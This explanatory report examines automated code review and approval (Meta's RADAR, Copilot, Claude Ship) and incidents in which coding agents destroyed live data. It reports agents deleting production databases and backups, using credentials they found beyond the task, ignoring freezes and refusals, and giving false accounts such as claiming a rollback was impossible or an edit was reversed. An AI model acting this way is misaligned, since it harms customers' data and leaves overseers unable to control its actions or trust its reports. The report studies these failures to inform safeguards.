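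The revert rate also includes only errors that somebody found. Nobody would have reverted the gift-card change, because nobody knew about it. A company whose people read less of its code may well find fewer faults, which would make its revert rate look better. Engineers also often fix a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than pull requests as a whole, but He and colleagues can't tell whether those fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. They found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. They conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they don't rule out a slower decline.

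Public projects show a similar decline in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 open-source repositories, most of them from AI developers, and counted how many pull requests had a formal review by a person other than the author. The rate stayed at about 80% for pull requests without traces of AI and was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with traces. This gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, so a small number of very prolific people probably account for it. Among contributors classed as operators of agent fleets, the rate fell below 30%. But it was only about 50% for this group in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so agents can't fully explain the low rate.

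The changes that most need scrutiny may get the least. In another sample of open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. Developers with little ownership of the code normally wait longer for approval, but they got these changes through faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

### More code than releases

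The queue at review helps explain why AI tools increase coding activity much more than software releases. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Autocomplete tools raised coding activity by 40%, interactive agents brought the cumulative rise to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the work, projects rose by 50% and releases by 30%. App stores received somewhat more new apps, but total app use did not rise.

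Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by a weak link. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A formula that economists often use for such cases shows how strict the limit is. Let A be AI effort and H human effort, both starting at 1, with equal weight in producing output Y:

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

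The exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If AI effort rises by 180%, from 1 to 2.8, and human effort stays at 1, output rises by only 24%. Unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are arbitrary, and review is only one of the human steps between writing code and releasing it. Still, the example shows why a company that has paid for agents soon wants to automate approval too.

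### Automatic approval, step by step

Meta built RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) to decide whether a change may ship. It runs each change through a series of filters and sends any change that fails one to a person.

RADAR first excludes open-source code, code that falls under American financial-reporting law and any change that needs extra review. Automated changes must come from a source that Meta has vetted. Many come from runbooks, which are prewritten prompts that tell an agent how to do one kind of job, such as removing unused code. A runbook needs a 60-day record with no production incidents, few reverts and few rejections by people before RADAR will merge its changes. Each runbook also has a daily limit, which can reach 2,000 changes if its record is good.

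Next comes a risk score. A machine-learning model predicts how likely each change is to cause trouble, mainly a production incident, and ranks it against other changes. A threshold of P20 lets through only the 20% that score as safest, and P50 lets through the safest half. The usual thresholds depend on who or what wrote the change:

| Source of the change | Risk threshold | AI review of each change | Main extra condition |
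|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script making the same mechanical edit in many places | none | no | People approve the script once |
| AI-generated bulk edits | P20 | yes | People vet the set-up |
| Agent runbook with a strong safety record | P50 | yes | Clean 60 days, daily limit |
| Other agent runbooks | P20 | yes | Clean 60 days, daily limit |
| A person | P5 | yes | Suitable role and on-call team |

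A person's change faces a stricter threshold than an agent's because a runbook repeats one narrow job and builds up a record on it, while a person may submit any kind of change. Each part of Meta can also set its own thresholds. One has relaxed its threshold for automated changes so far that it relies on the AI review instead of the score.

In that review, a language model reads the code and sorts each edit into categories. Deleting unused code, adding tests and changing the formatting count as safe. A logic error, a security hole or a large structural change counts as a risk, and any one of these sends the change to a person. To approve a change, the model must also report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. RADAR is supposed to catch changes to business logic that need human judgment, so a request to reorder the shop's discounts should go to a person. A change that its author describes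 as tidying but that also moves the gift-card step is more dangerous, because RADAR would stop it only if the model detected that the price could change.

An automated change that passes every filter merges after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. When a person writes the change, RADAR lets them release it at once and have a colleague review it afterwards. If the change meets stricter criteria, RADAR cancels that review. A review after release can find the gift-card fault, but by then the shop has charged some customers too much, so reviewing after release suits errors that are easy to undo.

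### How much Meta's figures prove

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. The changes it reviewed had one third the revert rate and one fiftieth the production incident rate of other changes.

Those ratios aren't a fair comparison of RADAR with human reviewers, because RADAR takes the safest changes and leaves people the rest. In an example of risk scoring from Adams and colleagues, the riskiest 10% of changes contain 60% of those that cause incidents. If 100 of 10,000 changes cause an incident, the riskiest 1,000 include 60 of them, a rate of 6%, and the other 9,000 include 40, a rate of 0.44%. The first group's rate is more than thirteen times the second's before any review. Combined with the stricter thresholds and the exclusions, selection could account for much of the fiftyfold difference. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign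 changes to RADAR at random. A fair test would send a random half of the qualifying changes to human reviewers.

Experts examined the incidents manually and judged that human reviewers would not have caught any of them. This suggests that RADAR was not letting through obvious mistakes, although the experts were judging in hindsight and the incidents include only failures that came to light.

Meta also relaxed the risk threshold from P25 to P50 and concluded that this did not reduce safety. RADAR's approval rate reached 60.31%, but the paper gives no earlier rate for comparison. Its revert and incident figures combine changes from before and after the switch, so a rise in incidents afterwards might not be visible. The paper also says the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%", but a time cannot fall by more than 100%. It probably means that changes reviewed by people took several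 times as long as the others.

### Approval as a product

Other companies can now buy a tool like the one Meta built for itself. GitHub lets a repository's owners require a set number of approvals before a change can merge, and since September 2026 its AI reviewer, Copilot, can give one of those approvals. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), the feature is off by default, and administrators can limit it to particular file paths. For example, a shop could let Copilot approve changes to help pages but not to the folder that holds the pricing code.

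File paths are a crude measure of risk, since a one-line edit to a shared settings file can do more damage than a rewrite of a whole page. Approval rules also have to settle who counts as an independent reviewer. Under GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, a person who asks Copilot's agent for a change can't give a required approval for it. This makes sense because that person is close to being the author. But in August 2026 GitHub extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own agent, and it announced no rule against Copilot approving that agent's work. A company that turns on all these features could refuse the requester's approval but accept one from the product that wrote the code.

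Anthropic moved in the same direction within the year. When it released an AI code reviewer in the spring, InfoQ (2026) reported that the tool supported human reviewers and did not approve pull requests. Inside Anthropic, the share of pull requests that received substantive comments had risen from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. That last figure measures false alarms but not how many faults the tool missed, which matters more once the tool can approve pull requests.

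In November 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Ship, which can approve code changes. *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a set of agents that review pull requests, fix them and apply a company's approval policy. One agent looks for bugs. Another, PR Steward, works through review comments, failing checks and merge conflicts, but does not approve changes. A third compares the change with a policy file written by the team and approves it if the policy allows. According to Anthropic's *Claude Ship*, teams can define their own risk categories instead of relying on file paths, name the people who must sign off on sensitive code, and decide whether the author's approval counts.

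Anthropic recommends starting in an observe mode, in which Claude posts its decision but approves nothing, and enforcing the policy once its decisions match those of the team's reviewers. This is a sensible way to find gross errors in the policy, but how well it tests safety depends on how good the reviewers were. If they silently approved most of what they reviewed, as reviewers did at the company He and colleagues studied, an approver that matches them will do the same.

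An approval also has to apply to the code that ships. An agent can push another edit after the review, so GitHub cancels Copilot's approval whenever someone adds new commits. *Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter rule at MewDesign, a small company that sells an AI design product. Each human approval there covers one exact version of the code and one environment, and permission to release to the test system never extends to production. In one recorded case, a new commit arrived after approval, and the workflow rejected both the approval and the old test results.

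### The least human review that seems safe

Anthropic's Claude Code team has gone further than most in reducing human review. Claude writes about 90% of the product's code. Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, say the team looks for the least human review time that doesn't increase reverts or incidents. Every change goes through tests and an AI review, in which several agents look for bugs and others vote on each finding. A separate security review can block the merge. A classifier then determines how much human review the change needs, and some changes need none.

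*Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports that from June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled and the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. This is a better record than that of He and colleagues' company, but the number of faulty changes may still have risen. If the volume exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more changes than before.

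A weakness of cutting human review until reverts or incidents rise is that silent failures add to neither count. If reviewers were mainly catching faults that tests and alarms would have caught anyway, cutting their time does little harm. But if they were the only ones catching silent faults, a team could remove them entirely and see no change in its measurements. Closely inspecting a random sample of merged changes, whether or not anyone had complained about them, would help to tell these cases apart.

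Without human review, people also lose knowledge of the code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete picture of the code in mind. Few people could do that for any large system, but human review used to ensure that at least two people had understood each change when it merged. Adams and colleagues consider the loss acceptable at Meta for now because RADAR's changes differ from the ones people usually review, but they expect this may change as automation spreads. The loss would affect whoever has to repair the system during an outage.

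### Hidden scenarios in place of a reader

In early 2026 StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to computer systems, described a "software factory" in which people neither write nor review the code. They write specifications, along with scenarios that describe what a user should be able to do from start to finish. The company stores the scenarios where the coding agents can't see them, and a language model judges how well the finished software satisfies them. To run many scenarios cheaply and safely, the team built working imitations of the outside services that its product connects to.

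Like other hidden tests written by someone else, the scenarios can expose faults that the agent's own tests miss. In the shop, a scenario in which a member pays with a $10 gift card and owes $80 would have exposed the gift-card fault, whatever the code looked like.

But the scenarios will cover gift cards only if someone thinks to include them. A human reviewer who reads the change sees gift cards mentioned in the code and may remember the problem, while a person writing scenarios from the finance team's request has no such reminder. Some faults also don't show up in what a user does, such as a password left in a log file or a slow memory leak. And if agents start to write the scenarios too, they can repeat the same misreading there and in the code.

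### Whether a second model is an independent check

Most of these systems rely on another model, or another copy of the same one, to catch what the author missed. The benefit of this second check depends almost entirely on how often both miss the same faults. If the author's own checks miss 10% of faults and a reviewer independently misses 10%, only 1% get past both. But if the reviewer overlooks half of the faults that the author missed, 5% get through.

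In the 1970s and 1980s, designers of safety-critical systems proposed having separate teams write the same program, running all the versions side by side and taking a majority vote. If the versions failed independently, the vote would be wrong much less often than a single program. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they did. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification, without working together, and Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million random inputs. The individual programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more often than if failures were independent. Some inputs were hard for everybody, and different programmers had made equivalent mistakes on them.

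Language models have more in common than those students did, because they learn from much of the same text and code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer shared more errors, but the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that a model acting as judge gives higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble its own. Both studies used models that newer ones have since replaced, and neither measured code review.

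Mehta's bug-fixing experiment, which is closer to the case, tested four models on 50 bugs. All four failed on eight of the bugs, whereas their separate failure rates predict about four if they had failed independently. The numbers are small, but they fit Knight and Leveson's explanation that some problems are hard for everyone. A second model could still help, because at least one of the four fixed each of the other 42 bugs.

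A developer, paddo, logged 51 occasions on which a second model reviewed a change that Claude had already passed. In 29 of them, the second model reported a serious bug. This gives only a rough idea of how much a second model can help, because the log covers one person's projects and paddo may have asked for a second opinion mainly on difficult changes. The log also leaves out any bugs that both models missed. Still, it is some evidence against using a single model for both writing and review, as the Claude Code team does.

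A reviewer's independence depends on the information it starts from as well as the model it uses. Pang and colleagues use the term "correlated review" for a review in which the reviewer shares the builder's premise and context and so repeats its conclusion. Suppose the agent describes its pull request as "free delivery on baskets of $50 or more, before vouchers, as finance asked". Any model that checks the code against this description will find that they match. Only a reviewer that starts from finance's original sentence, without the agent's summary, could notice that the sentence can be read another way. Pang and colleagues therefore have each agent reload the original request and the actual code, and they take evidence of success from a system other than the one that did the work.

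Human reviewers are losing some of their independence as well. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or to guide their review, and only 1% had never used AI in reviewing. Although 89% verified whether the AI's comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid, this check doesn't reveal problems the AI missed.

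### Outages blamed on AI-written code

In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that an internal Amazon briefing on a run of outages in the company's retail business listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the contributing factors. According to the newspaper, junior and mid-level engineers would now need a more senior engineer to approve such changes. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools.

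The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. A briefing can list a factor that contributed to just one of several incidents, and "assisted" can cover anything from an agent writing the change to an engineer asking a chatbot for advice. Nobody outside Amazon can determine how much of the trouble came from AI without the incident reports, so the case is weak evidence either way.

The reported sign-off rule also relies on senior engineers, the reviewers who are hardest to find. At the company in He and colleagues' study, about 90% of pull requests carried the AI label, so a rule like this would send nearly everything to the senior engineers. They would then have to choose between delaying the work and approving it unread.

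Companies that sell testing, monitoring and review tools have published surveys in which managers attribute outages to AI-written code. These surveys can show that managers are worried, but they are poor evidence that AI causes more outages. The companies profit from that worry, and they choose the questions and the respondents. Respondents usually answer from memory and may never have traced the outage to a particular change. Most importantly, the surveys rarely compare AI-written code with other code. If agents write 90% of a company's code and it is as reliable as the rest, about 90% of the outages caused by faulty code will still involve agent-written code. To show that AI-written code is worse, a survey would need to compare outages per change for both kinds of code, among changes of similar size and risk.

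## Acting on live systems: destructive commands and lost data

The reviews and approvals described so far apply to code, which is held in a pull request before it ships. An agent allowed to operate a live system can also send it commands, which take effect as soon as the system accepts them. Rollback can't restore customer records that a command has deleted, just as it couldn't correct the shop's mispriced orders.

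### From a command to lost data

Suppose the online shop asks an agent to clear old orders out of its test database. The agent sends a delete command to the company that hosts the shop's databases, along with a credential to prove that it may act for the shop. The credential might be a password or a token, which is a long string of characters. Anyone who has the token can use it, and the host often can't tell whether a person, a script or an agent sent the command.

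The host then checks what the token permits. One token might allow changes only to the test database, while another allows deleting anything the shop owns. If the token permits the deletion, the host may delete the data at once, ask for confirmation, or wait a few days so the shop can cancel. Once the data is gone, the shop depends on its backups, which help only if they are recent and the same command didn't delete them too.

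The shop and its host settle most of this long before the agent starts work, often without agents in mind. A token that grants too much access is a latent defect, a fault that does no harm until particular conditions occur. Until then, everything works normally, so no test fails and no alarm goes off.

### The PocketOS deletion

The agent that deleted a production database and its backups in nine seconds was working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to handle reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. PocketOS kept its database with Railway, a cloud hosting company, on a volume, a unit of storage much like a disk. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to Friday, 24 April 2026. The agent ran in Cursor, an AI code editor, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

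In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Crane describes how an agent hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in staging, the company's test environment. To fix the mismatch, the agent set out to delete a Railway volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for the company's services, and he didn't know that it also allowed every other action on the account, including deleting volumes.

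The agent then sent Railway a single request containing the token and the volume's ID, a string of letters and digits that didn't show whether the volume held test data or live data. The volume was the production one, and Railway's system accepted the token and deleted it and its backups without requiring confirmation. The newest backup that Crane could find was three months old.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume. However, an agent's account of its own actions is weak evidence of what caused them.

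On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. A less visible problem was that PocketOS's newest customers were missing from the restored copy, but the separate payment system kept billing them.

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, then contacted Crane, and Railway restored everything within 30 minutes, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Leib dates the recovery to Sunday, but Crane's post, as reproduced by Tom's Hardware, is dated Monday; time zones could explain the difference. By the time the data was restored, the rental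 businesses had been working from the old copy for about a day, so someone presumably had to merge their new bookings with the recovered data.

### Where the accounts differ

Crane and Railway disagree about the backups. Crane quotes Railway's documentation, which warned that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writing that the agent's request made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard and that Railway also keeps disaster backups of every customer's data at another site. The recovery shows that at least one good copy survived. But Crane couldn't see it or restore from it, so PocketOS had to wait for the right person at Railway to act.

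They also disagree about the token. Crane says that every Railway token could do anything. Abdelwahab says that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, and that Crane's had the widest access because the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. Both can be right, because the limits Abdelwahab describes restrict where a token works but not what it can do there. If the web addresses belonged to the live service, even a token limited to the production environment might have been able to delete the production volume. Customers shared this worry, and one reply to sungkhum's post about the incident on Railway's forum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, called the scope of the tokens "pretty dangerous".

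Cooper described the cause as a "rogue customer AI" that had a full-permission token and used an old route into the system. Crane blames both suppliers and points out that Cursor's documentation advertises guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production environments. Leib asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment and reported that neither answered. Leib also describes Cursor as Railway's product, but the two are separate companies.

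### Which safeguard would have been enough

Any one of several measures would probably have prevented most of the damage.

| Safeguard | Situation in April 2026 | Likely effect at PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Token that can only change web addresses | Token allowed every action | Railway refuses the request |
| Token that works only in staging | Token covered the whole account | Railway refuses the request |
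| Token that expires quickly | Long-lived token left in a file | Token has probably expired |
| 48-hour delay before deletion | Only for deletions in the dashboard | PocketOS undoes the deletion |
| Confirmation by a person | None for requests like the agent's | A person can refuse, if the prompt makes clear what is at stake |
| Recent backup under separate control | Newest usable copy three months old | PocketOS loses hours of data, not months |

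The 48-hour delay is the strongest candidate for a single fix, because it would have worked even though Crane had chosen the wrong token, the agent had ignored its instructions and nobody was watching. Crane contacted Railway publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, which would have left almost the full 48 hours to undo it. Railway already had the delay, but only for volumes deleted through the dashboard. Requests sent by programs took effect immediately, because automated scripts had relied on that for years. Railway has since extended the delay to those requests and to the deletion of backups.

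A delay of this kind protects against deletion of the volume, but an agent connected to the shop's database could still delete every order or overwrite every price. The delay also helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. PocketOS's customers noticed at once, but a company that deletes an archive it opens once a year could easily miss a two-day window.

### Replit and separate databases

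A similar accident in July 2025 had already led another company to change its product. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a platform where people create software by describing what they want. After nine days the agent deleted a production database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, but this did not cut off the agent's access. According to SaaStr's own account, the biggest problem was that the agent could reach the production database directly while the app was still in development.

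According to Fortune, the agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data himself. The false report could have done more lasting harm than the deletion, because a user who believed it would have given up on recoverable data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases, improvements to rollback, and a mode in which the agent only plans. Separation is the most dependable of these because it protects users who forget to switch on the planning mode. According to Replit's current documentation, a published app uses the production database while the editor uses the development one.

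Separation matters because many of these accidents begin when an agent is wrong about which system it is working on. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a live website, including a database with years of course data. Because of a set-up mistake on his new laptop, the automation did not correctly distinguish what was real from what was safe to delete, and Claude Code erased the production system instead of removing duplicates. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud support staff.

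*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a production system for a test one and destroyed its database, and that backups restored only part of the data. In September, TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reported a developer's allegation that Claude Code had deleted the files. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to junctions, which are folders that link to other folders. A program that deletes what it finds in a junction can erase files elsewhere.

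In each of these cases, the command might have been harmless in the environment the agent assumed it was in, so better judgment about when to delete would not necessarily have helped. An agent whose credentials work only in the test environment can make the same mistake without affecting production.

### The AWS cost tool

The most disputed case involves Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that a system used by AWS customers had been interrupted for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The agent had the same permissions as the engineer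 using it, and the engineer did not need a second person's approval.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions. It also said that no customer contacted the company about the interruption. Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh reported for Reuters that the region was in mainland China. Amazon told the *Financial Times* that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts.

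Amazon doesn't deny that an AI tool was involved, but called its involvement a coincidence. Its public statement describes the interruption as brief without saying how long it lasted, so the 13-hour figure and the claim that the agent chose to delete the environment still rest on anonymous sources. Overly broad permissions explain why the deletion was possible, but not why the agent chose it. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have done the same damage by hand, but that doesn't show how often an engineer would decide to delete a live environment as a repair. Amazon also said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its statements don't compare mistakes made with and without them.

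The report also described a second incident involving another Amazon coding tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but it had earlier said that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. An internal failure would be consistent with both statements. After the December interruption, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production. The episode is separate from the outages in Amazon's retail business and seems to have done little harm.

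### What 547 failure reports contain

Individual cases can't show which kinds of failure are typical. For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 16,586 public issues that users had filed on the GitHub pages of 13 AI coding tools and models. Three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates, and human annotators confirmed 547 as safety failures, which the paper defines as unintended harm during ordinary work, with no attacker involved. Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the failures as high or critical in severity, and 170 involved data loss.

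| Type of failure | Reports | Share of the 547 |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit instruction | 221 | 40.4% |
| Destroying data, code or system files | 134 | 24.5% |
| Getting round an access control | 100 | 18.3% |
| Claiming to have done something without evidence of doing it | 86 | 15.7% |
| Forging evidence, such as a test log | 53 | 9.7% |
| Presenting flawed or unchecked work as safe | 50 | 9.1% |

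One report can count under several types. In one report, a user told an agent to add new code to a live system without changing any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. The agent then claimed to have reversed the edit and said that a comparison of the files showed no changes, although the edit was still there. Hasan and Biswas label such claims "deception", but they use the word to describe what the agent wrote, not its intentions. When an agent works unattended, its closing summary may be all that anyone reads, so a false summary can hide a failure that people would otherwise notice.

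Bug fixing and setting up or configuring systems account for more than 65% of the failures, but they may simply be the tasks people most often give agents. The severity ratings are better evidence of risk, because they compare failures with each other rather than counting them. About two thirds of the failures in these two kinds of task were rated high or critical, while more than half of those in documentation and optimisation were rated lower. This fits Hasan and Biswas's view that harm grows with an agent's power to change things.

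They also conclude that agents rarely stop safely when they can't complete a task. The reports are poor evidence for this, because users have no safety failure to report when an agent stops and asks for help. The collection would therefore contain few such cases even if they were common.

One of the costliest failures in the collection looked like a success for months. A developer asked Claude Code to set up a small development database on Microsoft's cloud. The developer had only 35 megabytes of data, but the agent chose a business-grade database at $375 a month and duplicated other services the developer already had. It gave no warning, and everything worked. Six months later the developer received a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30. The charges had been in the billing records since the first month, so an automatic spending alert would have revealed the mistake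 almost at once.

### Why the reports give no failure rate

Of the 16,586 public reports, 547 (3.3%) described a confirmed safety failure. The agents' failure rate is unknown because nobody recorded how many tasks they attempted. It would be about 0.5% if these failures came from 100,000 tasks, and about 0.05% if they came from a million. The reports don't show which tools are more reliable either, because a popular tool attracts more reports even if it fails less often.

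The 547 are also only the failures that somebody noticed, traced to an agent and wrote up in public. A company whose agent damages customer data has good reasons to deal with it privately. Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that visible, severe failures are more likely to be reported publicly, and that their filtering may have dropped poorly documented ones. The count also leaves out any failures not yet discovered when they gathered their reports. The one behind the $2,400 bill would have been missing had they done so a month before the bill arrived.

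Some errors are in the opposite direction. The reports are users' own accounts, often written in anger, and few include a record of what the agent did. Most concern models from 2025. The collection is useful for learning what can go wrong, but much less useful for estimating how often it does.

### Written instructions and enforced permissions

PocketOS had given its agent written rules, which Crane calls "advisory, not enforcing". One of them, which the agent quoted afterwards, prohibited destructive commands in git, the program that stores versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Such a rule is part of the language model's input, along with the task and the error messages, and all of that input influences what the model does next. The rule makes a destructive command less likely but can't block it. Railway's check on a token, by contrast, is ordinary code, so its result doesn't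 depend on what the agent has read.

The rule also didn't cover deleting a storage volume, because that is not a git command. Whoever writes a list of prohibited actions has to think of each one in advance, whereas a token that permits only changes to web addresses also blocks actions nobody thought of.

Hasan and Biswas found that the most common contributing factor, present in 244 of the 547 failures, was that an agent put its main task ahead of a limit the user had set. This doesn't show that agents usually ignore instructions, because users have nothing to report when an instruction works. Written rules take little effort to write and probably prevent many mistakes, but they are a poor final safeguard for a production database.

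Enforced limits also vary in strength, depending on what enforces them. The agent's own program usually runs on the developer's machine, and several of the reports describe failures there. One agent left its assigned folder and edited another project. In another report, a user answered "no" to a permission prompt for an edit, and the agent deleted the code anyway. Crane cites a Cursor employee who admitted in December 2025 that the mode restricting agents to planning had a critical bug. The service that holds the data is better placed to refuse a command, because the agent can't alter the service's checks.

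That protection fails if the agent can find a stronger credential. PocketOS never gave its agent the token it used to delete the database. Hasan and Biswas describe a similar case, in which a user asked an agent to investigate an authorisation error. The agent searched the machine, took production passwords from a settings file and put them in a request, which exposed them in an outside company's logs. A narrow credential isn't enough if the agent's workspace also contains the developer's broad ones, so it is safer to run the agent in a separate workspace with no other credentials in it.

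Short-lived credentials reduce the risk from forgotten ones, because a token that expires after an hour is useless to an agent that finds it in an old file a month later. Railway's newer connection for AI tools issues short-lived tokens through a browser login, stores none on disk, and lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project, so Abdelwahab goes too far in saying that the connection's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. Short-lived credentials also do little to stop an agent that misuses a valid one within seconds of receiving it.

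Backups need the same separation. If the agent's credential can delete both the database and its backups, one mistaken command can remove both. The shop could keep copies in a second account that no agent can log in to, and regularly practise restoring from them. Daily copies would still leave up to a day of orders at risk. Restoring a backup also can't undo actions with effects outside the database, such as emailing 10,000 customers or leaking a password. For actions like these, the shop has to deny the agent permission or have a person approve each one beforehand.

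### Approval prompts

Many coding agents can pause and ask a person before they run a command, but this protection depends on the person reading each request. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day, and one request in 10,000 would do serious harm. The person will see a harmful request about once every 50 working days, after approving thousands of harmless ones. By then, approving requests without reading them will have saved hours and almost never done harm.

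The evidence that people respond this way is indirect. Nolan reports that some programmers let Claude Code make more decisions without asking, partly to save time. Grigorev wrote that by letting the agent make and carry out changes from start to finish, he had removed the checks that should have prevented his loss. Human code reviewers studied by He and colleagues approved more changes without comment as the number of changes grew. None of these sources measures how often people approve a dangerous command, or how many prompts it takes before they stop reading.

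Even an attentive person needs the right information. If the prompt had shown the PocketOS request as the agent sent it, Crane would have had to decide whether to delete a volume with a meaningless ID. The agent's own summary might have been worse, because it could have repeated the agent's mistake and described the volume as part of staging. Railway could have used its own records to explain in the prompt that the volume held PocketOS's production database and that deleting it would also remove the backups, and Crane would very likely have refused.

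The person also has to be the one who answers the confirmation request. A web page that asks the user to type "DELETE" will slow down a hurried engineer, but an agent can easily type the word. Crane wants confirmation through a separate channel, such as a text message or an email. Email would be a poor choice if the agent can read the user's inbox.

The best way to keep people reading approval prompts is to need fewer of them. If deletions wait 48 hours and anyone on the team can cancel them, the agent doesn't have to ask before each one. Railway's dashboard can also collect a set of changes and show them to a person as one list before any take effect. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and one in a thousand is irreversible, a person will see a prompt about once every five days, which is rare enough to read each one properly. An agent that reaches an irreversible action at night will have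 to wait until morning, and companies that automate to avoid such waits will be tempted to let it proceed without approval.

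## How small error rates produce rare severe failures

A company that lets agents act without asking is relying on their worst mistakes being rare. A failure rate of one in 100,000 is safe for a single action, but busy agents can take 100,000 actions in two days, which would produce one failure on average. The company therefore needs to know how many failures to expect across all its agents' actions, and whether its tests could have shown that the rate is that low.

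### From one action to a year of work

Let p be the chance that one action fails, so the chance that it goes right is 1 − p. If each action succeeds or fails independently of the others, two actions both go right with a chance of (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n actions all go right with a chance of (1 − p)^n. In every other case at least one fails:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose the online shop's agents take 50,000 actions a day, such as issuing refunds and correcting stock levels. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure is about 39% in a day and 97% in a week. A lower rate delays the first failure, but often only for a short time.

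| Chance that one action fails | At least one failure in a day | In 30 days | In a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 39% | almost certain | almost certain |
| 1 in a million | 5% | 78% | almost certain |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.5% | 14% | 84% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.05% | 1.5% | 17% |

The same arithmetic applies to a long task in which every step has to work. If a task has 1,000 steps, each step is 99.9% reliable and the agent can't recover from errors, the whole task succeeds about 37% of the time (0.999^1000). At 99% per step, it would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts. For the whole task to succeed 99% of the time, each step could fail only about once in 100,000 attempts.

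### How often, and how bad

Most failures do little harm, so a company also needs to know how many are severe and how many of those go unseen. Suppose it makes a million changes a year with these made-up but plausible rates:

| Step | Share | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in a year | | 1,000,000 |
| Defective | 1% | 10,000 |
| Severe | 1% of the defective | 100 |
| Undetected | 5% of the severe | 5 |

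The company ends the year with five severe silent failures, although 99% of its changes were fine and it caught 95% of the severe defects.

The result is the product of four inputs, so halving any one of them halves the result, but the company knows some of them better than others. It can count its changes exactly. It can estimate the defective share from bug reports and the severe share from incident records, though both sources leave out problems nobody found. The undetected share is the least known of the four and could make the result badly wrong. The company's records would show 95 severe failures whether there were no others, another five that nobody had noticed, or another 95.

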